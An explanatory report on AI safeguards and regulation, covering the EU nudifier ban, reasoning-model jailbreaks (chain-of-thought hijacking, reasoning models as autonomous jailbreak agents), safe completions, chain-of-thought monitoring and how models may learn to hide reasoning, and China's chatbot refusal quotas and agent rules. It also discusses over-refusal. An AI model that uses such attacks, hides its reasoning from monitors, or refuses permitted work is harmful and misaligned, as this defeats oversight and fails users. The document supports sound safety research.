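Nudification apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The typed request may be a few ordinary words about clothing, which a text filter is unlikely to block. The harm comes from the resulting picture and the lack of consent, and a classifier can't determine from a photograph whether the person in it agreed.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, didn't list nudifier apps among its prohibited practices. Worldwide outrage in 2026 over non-consensual nudes made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, led to pressure to add them, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The EU was already revising the Act through amendments the European Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Members of the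 European Parliament sought to add the ban to those amendments, and negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. The amended law took effect on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

It is unclear why these apps were originally omitted. The form of the law is a likelier explanation than novelty, because such apps had existed since at least 2019. The 2024 list bans particular practices, such as social scoring. The Act dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, which let viewers know that a picture is fake but do little for the person shown.

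The new ban covers apps made for this purpose, but it also forbids companies to put AI systems on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). This matters for general chatbots like Grok, which can produce these images even though they aren't sold for that purpose. The rule doesn't prescribe a particular filter, so developers can change their methods as models change, but regulators and courts will have to decide which measures are reasonable.

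## Reasoning models: safeguards that check only the question and the answer

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 produce a reasoning trace as well as an answer. The trace can run to thousands of words, in which the model works out what the user wants, tries an approach and corrects its mistakes. Reasoning models also do better on hard problems when they can use more computation on each answer. This has made training compute, which some laws use to decide which models to regulate, a poorer guide to ability.

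Most safeguards for chat models inspect the question, the answer or both, but not the reasoning trace a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's first use of the trace, however, was to improve refusals.

### Teaching models the written rules

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi's *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that a chat model has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word. It has also usually never been shown the rules it is supposed to follow. In ordinary refusal training, people or AI models judge answers by the rules, and the chat model has to infer the rules from those judgements. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes jailbreaks and needless refusals to these two limitations, and describes a training method meant to remove them.

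The method starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. OpenAI puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, sends the model a set of requests, and collects its answers along with reasoning traces that refer to the rules. It filters out the bad examples, deletes the rules from the remaining prompts, and fine-tunes the model on the examples that are left. The model learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them in the prompt. OpenAI then trains it with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules. Nobody has to write example traces or answers.

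In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks o1, in a simple code, for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. A filter for harmful words would find only scrambled letters. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, works through the policy and decides to refuse.

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Those two aims had usually conflicted, as they did in an early version of GPT-4. The models are long out of date, but OpenAI used o1's safety training method again for o3 and built GPT-5's safety training on it.

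A month later, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) gave a second reason for optimism. It tested two early o1 models by letting them spend more computation on each answer, without training them against the attacks in the test. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero, although there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models. It seemed possible that models would become safer simply by thinking for longer.

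Later work suggests these gains may not apply as widely. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model already resists attacks fairly well. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) examined training weaker models on traces from strong reasoning models, using seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A more capable teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student, and the largest student lost about half of its general ability when trained on the smallest teacher's traces.

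The students also kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. When the researchers drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. Inside the model, the unsafe answers looked more like those of the original, untrained student. Picking whichever answer looked least like the original cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average. The researchers describe the loss in performance as minimal, but their table shows scores falling by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test. Learning to reason about rules therefore seems to add a new habit without fully replacing the old ones, much as refusal training left harmful knowledge in place.

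### Harmful text in the trace

A model can write out harmful material in its trace and then refuse in its answer. *TRACE*, an August 2026 benchmark from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, gives an example. (It is unrelated to the work of the same name on agents.) A user asks how to get a banned item past airport security. The model's trace describes ways to hide the item, but its answer declines to help.

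The benchmark tests whether classifiers notice unsafe content in prompts, reasoning traces and answers. It contains 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, some harmless and some harmful, and 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer from four models. Three other AI models labelled each part safe or unsafe by majority vote. The researchers then ran 18 classifiers on the prompts, traces and answers separately, though a classifier judging a trace or an answer also saw the prompt.

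They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of unsafe texts caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 100. The table shows five of the 18 and the average.

| Classifier | Prompts | Traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88 | 84 | 86 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88 | 76 | 84 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86 | 60 | 70 |
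| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67 | 51 | 63 |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | 40 | 24 | 35 |
| Average of all 18 | 76 | 66 | 71 |

Traces were the hardest part for most classifiers, but they scored only about four points lower on traces than on answers on average, so some classifiers built for prompts and answers evidently work fairly well on traces too. The best one still missed 14% of the unsafe traces and flagged 16% of the safe ones. When the original request was in code, its F1 score on traces fell to 39, and the score of PolyGuard 8B, second best on traces overall, fell to 15. In OpenAI's example, o1 detected the same kind of trick, so a model's own reasoning can catch things that an outside classifier can't.

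The benchmark labels 46% of the traces unsafe. This is not an estimate of how often unsafe traces occur in ordinary use, because two of the four models had been modified to remove their refusals and more than half of the prompts were harmful.

How much a harmful trace matters depends on who can read it. Users of o1 saw only the answer and a summary of the trace, so a classifier that checked both would cover everything they saw. Someone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read the whole trace. If a product displays its traces, a classifier that checks only prompts and answers is incomplete in the sense defined earlier.

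Wu and colleagues found that when an attacker can see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently makes the model less robust, which undermines the argument that longer reasoning makes models safer. One likely reason is that a longer text has more places where something harmful can appear.

Blocking every reasoning trace that mentions something dangerous would be a poor remedy, though. A model often has to work out what a request would lead to before deciding to refuse, and some of that reasoning will look alarming out of context.

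### When longer reasoning weakens refusals

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, October 2025) presented stronger evidence against the belief that more reasoning makes a model safer. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford, first tested one open model, s1-32B, on 100 harmful requests. The model complied with 27% of the requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to almost nothing, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer.

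The last figure comes from a changed prompt, so its wording may account for part of the increase. But the rise from 27% to 51% involved no such encouragement. In this model, ordinary reasoning was associated with fewer refusals.

The team then built an attack that exploits this effect and tried it on 100 harmful requests. It succeeded 94% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini, 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100% against Grok 3 Mini. Three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models succeeded between 5% and 22% of the time against Claude. In the *Fortune* article *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, Nolan (2025) reported a success rate of more than 80% in some tests.

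To find out why, Zhao and colleagues studied the refusal direction, the pattern in a model's activations that people erase from open models to stop them refusing. They compared reasoning traces from Qwen3 14B that ranged from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As traces got longer, the refusal signal weakened for harmful requests but changed little for harmless ones. The model's attention to the harmful words in the request also fell.

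Other experiments found, by contrast, that an intact reasoning trace can support a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) interfered with the internal activity of a small open reasoning model to make it stop refusing. This reversed 39% of refusals when they left the original trace in place and 70% when they removed it, so the trace helped sustain the refusals. When the model wrote a new trace under the same interference, 94% of refusals reversed, which shows that the trace is also a second point of attack.

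Yamaguchi and colleagues found something similar in four open reasoning models. Erasing the refusal direction worked less reliably on them than on chat models and damaged their other abilities more. But in models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning trace could determine whether the model refused. Chat models had the same weakness in the first words of the answer, so reasoning seems to have moved it earlier in the text.

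What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons, which would help reconcile these results. OpenAI trained o1 to use its reasoning trace to consider the request and the rules, but a model may not do so when a user is trying to prevent it. Increasing the reasoning setting isn't a dependable safeguard either. Against GPT-5 mini, the attack succeeded 72% of the time with minimal reasoning, 76% with low and 68% with high, differences too small to mean much in a sample of 50 requests.

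Nolan also describes a possible defence that tracks the model's safety signals at each step and returns the model's attention to the harmful part of the request when those signals weaken. It did well in early tests. It needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company could add it to its own model, but a customer who sees only questions and answers could not.

### Reasoning models as attackers

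Reasoning models can also attack other models. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) describes an experiment in which four reasoning models each tried to talk nine target models into giving harmful instructions. The researchers wrote one set of instructions for the attackers, which included a goal and advice on persuasion. Each attacker then planned and held a ten-turn conversation without help. There were 70 harmful goals, and three AI judges rated each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

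The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% is easy to misread. It means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one attacker got the top score from at least one target. Each goal had 360 chances to succeed, because the paper tested 36 pairs of models for ten turns each. Even in cybercrime, the most vulnerable category, only 7.9% of replies got the top score.

The results for individual targets are more useful. The table counts the goals on which at least one of the four attackers got the top score.

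| Target model | Goals reached, of 70 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.9% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's safety training held up well here, but the attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded against the same model 94% of the time. Although the two studies used different requests and scoring, a gap this wide makes it risky to call a model robust after testing it against only one type of attack.

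Attackers varied as much as targets. DeepSeek-R1 reached 63 of the 70 goals, whereas Qwen3 235B reached nine, partly because Qwen3 kept revealing its plan to the target. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for success, because DeepSeek-V3, a model without it, got only four top scores in 900 replies when it played the attacker. That comparison rests on one model and ten of the goals, which is too little to show that an attacker needs reasoning. Reasoning clearly isn't enough to make a good attacker either, since Qwen3 235B can reason and the average harm in its conversations was lower than in DeepSeek-V3's.

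The conversations mattered, because when the researchers put the same harmful requests directly to the targets, the worst result was a top score on about 4% of them. This is the problem of divided tasks again, but now a machine divides the task. A person no longer needs skill or patience to lead a model through a conversation in which no single message looks alarming, and can run many such conversations at once. Setting this up still takes some skill, because a brief instruction to jailbreak the target didn't work without further advice.

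A simple defence worked surprisingly well. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message the target model received, instructing it to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had asked for or built up to something harmful. With the reminder in place, DeepSeek-R1 got five top scores in 900 attempts. The researchers didn't measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt, and an attacker who runs the target model can delete the reminder.

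### From refusing to answering safely

Refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is acceptable, but many requests can't be sorted that way. OpenAI illustrates this with two versions of a question about setting off fireworks material from a distance, both asking for the same technical details. Its model o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason about its rules, but in the reasoning traces OpenAI published, o3 did so only for the version it refused.

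*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) described the replacement that OpenAI had put into GPT-5. The model still learns to reason about written rules, but it now chooses between answering fully, giving general guidance without the dangerous details, and declining with a short reason and safer alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to test whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for it.

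During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how safe the answer is (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A dangerous answer with a safety score of s = 0 gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but hardly helps, so with a helpfulness score of h = 0.1 it gets a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with h = 0.6 gets 0.6. These values are only illustrations, but they show why a model trained this way will give a safe answer where it can instead of refusing.

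The best evidence comes from two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. On about 9,000 prompts taken from ChatGPT traffic, the new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, slightly less safe when the user made an openly malicious request for help with wrongdoing, and about equally safe otherwise. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%.

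GPT-5 also did better than o3, by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. Among their unsafe answers to risky biology questions, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The paper also reports that helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. That result deserves less weight because a bare refusal gets the lowest score by definition, so a model that explains its refusals was bound to score higher.

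Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had already reported an approach similar to OpenAI's when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, favouring answers that follow the policy and are more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on the same idea and proposes a variant that makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

Once models answer in this way, the refusal rate is a much weaker measure of safety. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. The first refuses 60 and gives dangerous details in the other 40. The second refuses 20, gives a safe overview in 75 and gives dangerous details in 5. The first model refuses three times as often but gives eight times as many harmful answers. A developer required to meet a minimum refusal rate on such questions would have a reason to choose the first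 model.

Refusal rates are still useful for openly malicious requests, which the model should decline under OpenAI's policy even if the information is harmless. For other requests, a test has to grade what the answer would enable someone to do. This takes more work and judgement than counting refusals, and the results are easier to dispute.

### Reading the trace

The trace can also provide evidence that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) proposed monitoring it for such signs in addition to using other safeguards, since some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

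Monitoring the reasoning trace suits agents especially well, because a tool call may look ordinary while the trace shows its purpose. In the tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, for example, a monitor that read Claude's objections to a jailbreak could have flagged Claude's request for passwords before the call ran. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that a monitor can trigger an automatic block or call in a person. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say that developers now commonly have a language model review an agent's actions, its trace or both.

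Training a model to keep harmful text out of its reasoning trace could make the trace less useful for monitoring, because the model may learn to leave out whatever would be penalised. OpenAI gave this as a reason not to train o1's raw trace to follow its policies. In the reinforcement learning for GPT-5's safe completions, the reward likewise depended only on the prompt and the final answer. A company that wants to monitor traces may therefore have to tolerate some harmful text in them and hide the traces from users.

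Korbak and colleagues warned from the start that the opportunity to monitor visible reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In December 2026, less than a year and a half later, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight.

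## China's generative AI standard: refusal quotas for chatbots, then new rules for agents

China wrote safeguards designed for chatbots into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which specifies how long a keyword list should be, how many test questions to use and what share of them a model should refuse. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, more than two years after OpenAI first let developers connect its models to other programs, but none of its numbered tests covers tool calls. The Chinese government issued a separate policy for agents about six months after the standard took effect.

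### From technical document to national standard

In July 2023, seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services. The measures require a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilise people to assess the service's safety and file it with the authorities. They don't include a test for companies to run.

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued a technical document called TC260-003 on 29 February 2024. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the document as groundwork for a future national standard and counts more than 30 specific risks in it. Some, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, are familiar in other countries. Others come from Chinese censorship, as does the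 document's guidance on questions about the country's political system and history.

A draft of the national standard followed in May 2024, and two government agencies issued the final version on 25 April 2025. The full translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek among the organisations that drafted it, so some of the companies it applies to helped write it.

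The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so departing from it does not by itself break the law. But the introduction links this standard to filing, testing and evaluation, and it also serves as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators. A company that has to file its chatbot therefore has a strong reason to meet the standard's figures, because officials can check its results against them.

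### What the standard counts

| What an assessor checks | Figure | Part of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | at least 90% | Main text and Appendix B |
| Keyword list | at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | Appendix B |
| Questions for testing answers | at least 2,000, updated monthly | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500, updated monthly | Appendix B |
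| Refusals of those questions | at least 95% | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should answer | at least 500 | Appendix B |
| Refusals of those questions | at most 5% | Appendix B |

Of these figures, only the 90% appears in the main text, which sets out what providers "shall" do. The main text also requires a model to refuse questions that are plainly extreme or plainly invite illegal content, and to answer all others, but it sets no percentage for this. The refusal quotas come from Appendix B, which the standard labels "for reference", so a provider could in principle use another method to show that its model refuses properly. But the appendix contains the only detailed test in the standard, and under it a model that misses any one of the figures for output fails that part of the assessment.

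An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank of 2,000 and has people check the model's answers. The assessor then draws at least 1,000 for a check by keywords, classifiers or similar tools. At least 90% of the answers must pass each check. To test refusals, the assessor draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks.

A model that refuses everything would fail the 5% limit. Many of the questions a model should answer concern China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups and history, so a model that avoids every sensitive subject would fail too.

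With a sample of 300 questions, luck can affect whether a model passes. A model that would refuse 93% of all such questions has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% on the sample, and one that would refuse exactly 95% passes a little more than half the time.

These percentages are not comparable with the refusal rates in most of the experiments described earlier, because the bank of questions to refuse has to cover only 17 of the 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The full list includes endangering someone's physical or mental health, but the refusal questions don't have to cover that. No entry mentions weapons or hacking, although one covers any other content that the law prohibits. A model could meet the Chinese quota and still help with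 a cyberattack, even in plain text.

### Where the standard kept up

The question banks have to cover every form of content that a service produces, including images, audio and video, but this requirement doesn't extend to the forms of content it accepts. If a chatbot accepts photographs but replies only in text, an assessor could fully comply with the appendix by using typed questions, and would never test a request that appears only in a picture.

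The standard also covers models that run on a phone or another device. The provider has to include a module that checks answers against a keyword list, keeps logs and updates itself when the device is online. The device's owner can disable this module. The requirements apply to companies that provide a service, not to people who download a model's weights and run them privately.

One rule in the main text would still help in that situation because it applies before the model is trained. Providers must not collect training data from a source if sampling shows that more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and they must filter what they do collect. Someone who downloads the model can't switch this off, though filtering has the limits described earlier.

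The standard requires providers to have a procedure for reassessing their models after every important update. This is probably its most useful provision for companies that adapt other developers' models, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals without anyone noticing.

### Nothing to count for tool calls

The model has no tools in any of the numbered tests in Appendix B. The assessor asks the model questions and checks its responses for the 31 risks. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, and a strict assessor might argue that this includes tool calls and reasoning traces. Including tool calls would make little difference, because the risks concern the content of text or pictures, and a command to delete a folder contains only the folder's name.

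Two clauses in the main text could apply to an agent. One requires providers to monitor inputs for attacks, including injection attacks. The other requires protection suited to the risk for services used in fields such as finance, medicine and automatic control. But under the appendix, assessors check both by reading the provider's documents and logs, and do not measure how often the protection works.

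The refusal quota can miss unsafe tool calls. Suppose an assistant with access to a company's email and payment system refuses 285 of 300 questions, exactly the 95% it needs to pass, but also makes an unsafe tool call in a tenth of those refusals. About 28 harmful actions would go unrecorded. If the assessor counted only refusals without such a call, the assistant would score about 86% and fail. The tenth is an invented figure, but it falls within the range that Cartagena and Teixeira measured.

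The weekly and monthly updates keep the lists current, but they don't solve this problem. If people start using a new slang word for an illegal drug, the provider can add it within a week, but the filter still looks for words in text. If an agent told to tidy a shared drive deletes the company's contracts, expanding the list from 10,000 keywords to 20,000 won't stop it. The provider would have to inspect the command, the permission behind it and what the user had asked for, which a duty to update the list doesn't require.

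A provider could add questions about tool use to its monthly update, which would help a little, but under the appendix the assessor would still count refusals in the answers.

The refusal quota did not fully cover harm done through tool calls even on the day it took effect. TC260-003 appeared eight months after OpenAI introduced function calling, and the final standard appeared three months after the release of Operator. As of December 2026, the quota still works for harmful text from a hosted chatbot.

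People in the Chinese software industry had already seen the need for separate rules for agents. On 10 October 2025, three weeks before the national standard took effect, the China Software Industry Association published a voluntary standard, *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025).

The quota is also outdated for a reason unrelated to agents, which is that it divides questions into those to refuse and those to answer. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give a safe partial answer where they can. The standard doesn't define a refusal, so it is unclear how an assessor should score a reply that explains the general subject but leaves out the dangerous details.

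### The case for a floor that regulators can check

China's standard would have been harder to enforce without numbers. The clause on protection suited to the risk has none, and it applies to agents as well as chatbots, but it is very hard to fail. A provider writes a document describing its protection, the assessor confirms that the document exists, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the protection is enough.

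By contrast, an official can check the refusal quota in an afternoon by drawing 300 questions, running them and comparing the result with the provider's claim. An outside laboratory can repeat the test. A small company with no safety researchers can learn what it has to do before it files, and the limit on unnecessary refusals discourages it from making a chatbot that refuses harmless questions. The standard was written mainly to keep harmful content from reaching the public, and that content still reaches people through the chatbot answers that the test measures.

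But these figures are less reliable than they look. The appendix describes how to build the question banks but doesn't supply the questions, so a provider that assesses itself can write its own. The main text also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the provider uses the same questions for both, a good score may show only that the model has learned those questions. CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

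The quota is therefore defensible as a minimum standard for chatbots. But a company or an official could mistake a pass for evidence that an agent built on the same model is safe.

### Rules for agents in 2026

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other bodies responded by issuing the Implementation Opinions on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives the official definition, which covers systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks on their own. The policy promotes agents as well as regulating them, and lists 19 areas where the government wants them used.

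The agent framework differs most clearly from the chatbot standard in its rules on who may make decisions. The framework, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, separates decisions into three levels: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides on its own and the final say over those decisions. The agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

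In a banking assistant, for example, the agent might check a balance on its own and pay a bill once the customer approves, while only the customer could take out a loan. A safeguard built on these levels would check whether each action is permitted. It wouldn't depend on how a refusal is worded or how a request is formatted, so the approach could keep working through several generations of models.

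So far it is only an idea, because the Opinions call for somebody to define the boundaries but don't list which decisions belong at which level. Much of the rest is instructions to research, explore or promote something, so nobody could test an agent against the Opinions as they stand.

The Opinions are more definite about who should check agents. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the government relies mainly on companies' own assessments and on the platforms that distribute agents. The Opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

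TC260 then consulted on security guidelines for deploying and using agents from 31 March to 15 April and issued them on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* explains that they are meant to help individuals and organisations assess, deploy, operate and eventually retire an agent securely. The 2025 standard, by contrast, addresses the companies providing a service. Addressing users makes sense because the organisation that installs an agent often decides which files and accounts it can reach.

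On 29 July, TC260 published two more drafts, one on AI browsers and one on how agents interact with other systems. USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) notes that they also cover companies that provide tools for agents, which a rule about chatbots did not need to cover. The public had until 12 August to comment.

None of these guidelines is binding. They belong to a series of technical documents offering practical guidance, according to the preface of another draft, TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). Eight documents on connecting agents to one another are also non-binding. The standards authorities approved them on 22 May as guiding technical documents, according to *新法规目录* (2026), Han Kun Law Offices' list of new rules. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that this framework gives agents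 digital identities. These could help investigators work out which agent carried out an action.

Industry guidance is more concrete about safeguards. In June, Xinhua's website and a government research institute published a guide for assistant agents with five levels of security. Cao and Xiang (2026), in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, contrast it with earlier industry standards, which mostly dealt with the safety of a model's output. The guide calls for a gateway that tool calls have to pass through, only the permissions a task needs, and human review of risky operations. In finance, a person has to review every operation that moves money. Assessors would read documents, examine settings and try to break in. These measures do check agents' actions, although the article is partly an advertisement in which Xinhua promotes its own news archive as a source of reliable knowledge for agents. In November,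 twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary convention on agents, according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

### The mandatory standard still to come

In July 2026 the Standardization Administration approved a plan to draft a standard setting basic security requirements for agents offered to the public. The Q in the plan's number means the standard will be mandatory, unlike the chatbot standard, whose number has a T. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (Yi, 2026) calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security, and says it is needed because the risk has spread from the content a model produces to the actions an agent takes on its own. The three lead drafters, one of which is China Mobile, intend to turn broad safety principles into technical requirements that an assessor can test, for use in supervision and in deciding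 which products may enter the market.

Approval of a plan only starts the drafting. As of early December 2026, China's existing laws apply to agents. These include a revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, which has general provisions on AI risk monitoring. But the authorities have no mandatory test for an agent's tool calls, and their most detailed official figures are still those for chatbots.

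TC260 revises its general guidance faster than its standards. In September it published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third edition in three years. The framework describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and it has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also acknowledges that people can remove the safeguards of open models. Yearly revision is practical for a document of principles and advice, but it would be much harder for a standard with test methods that companies have to prepare for. GB/T 45654, for example, took effect more than six months after it was published.

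The drafters of the mandatory standard will also have to decide whose conduct to test. In *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (Legal Daily, 4 December 2026), the law scholar Zhao Jingwu points out that the provider doesn't control everything that can go wrong with an agent. A user may grant it too many permissions, and a stranger may plant instructions on a web page that it reads. Zhao wants the duties of developers, providers, deployers and users to depend on how much control each has, and doubts that existing duties such as risk assessment and algorithm filing cover the whole process. Zhao also discusses a new national plan for information technology, which calls for better assessment and filing of agents and on-device models.

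Zhao also proposes logging and auditing what agents do, mainly so that courts and regulators can establish who caused the harm. An assessor would need the same records to find the 28 tool calls in the example above.

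## The EU's training-compute threshold and its code of practice

China's standard sets how often a chatbot should refuse. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models. It uses a training-compute threshold to help decide which developers have these duties, and a code of practice describes the duties mostly by the result developers have to achieve.

### A trigger for duties

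The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Systemic risk here means the risk of large-scale harm connected with the abilities of the most advanced models, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

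The threshold determines which models the duties apply to. It is not itself a safeguard, and a model below it can still be harmful. If the number goes out of date, the duties stay the same but apply to the wrong models.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute C from N, the number of parameters a model uses for each token, and D, the number of tokens in its training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

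For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The initial training of DeepSeek's V3 used a third of the threshold compute. A month after releasing V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on it. R1 was an effective attacker in the jailbreak experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues. R1 would have crossed the threshold only if its later training had used twice as much compute as the initial training, and it almost certainly used far less.

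### Why the number says less about ability

When the EU negotiated the Act, developers improved their models mainly by making the initial training larger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) explains why this suited regulators. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track. Training compute also roughly predicted a model's capability, and only a few large companies could afford enough of it. A compute threshold could therefore pick out the riskiest models and leave small companies and ordinary users alone.

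Reasoning models weakened this link because they improve through later training and through computation at answer time. A model of V3's size needs about 74 billion FLOP (2 × 37 billion) for each token it writes. A 500-token reply takes about 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP, and writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning first makes the total about 40 times as high. The extra computation can make the model much better at hard problems, but it adds nothing to the training compute.

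Caputo argues that the threshold may miss the source of a reasoning model's ability unless regulators stretch the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far". This is too pessimistic about later training, because recital 111 of the Act counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data before release. The objection holds for the computation a model uses when answering, which no reading of "training" would cover.

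Caputo's case relied partly on reports from late 2024 that leading companies had begun to get disappointing results from larger training runs. Caputo acknowledged that experts disagreed about this, and that computation at answer time might favour companies with the most chips. But even if larger training runs keep working, the threshold becomes less reliable when developers can also make models more capable with less training compute.

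A fixed threshold can miss an efficient new model, and it can also impose heavy duties on ordinary ones. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in July 2025 that the threshold could cover too many models, in a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold when the Act passed, but the experts cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. Many of those would no longer be among the most advanced.

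### The case for keeping a threshold

Even so, the threshold is easy to apply as a first filter, because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, using little more than the model's size and the amount of data. Capability tests take experts and time, and they can underestimate a model if the testers don't know how to get its best performance. Without a numerical threshold, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would have to decide which of a very large number of models to test first.

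The European Commission can also change the threshold without the full legislative process, according to its FAQ on the Act. It can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a model like R1 despite its low training compute. The drafters of the safety chapter also wanted the Commission to give developers a quick and reliable way to show that a model above the threshold shouldn't be classed as posing systemic risk.

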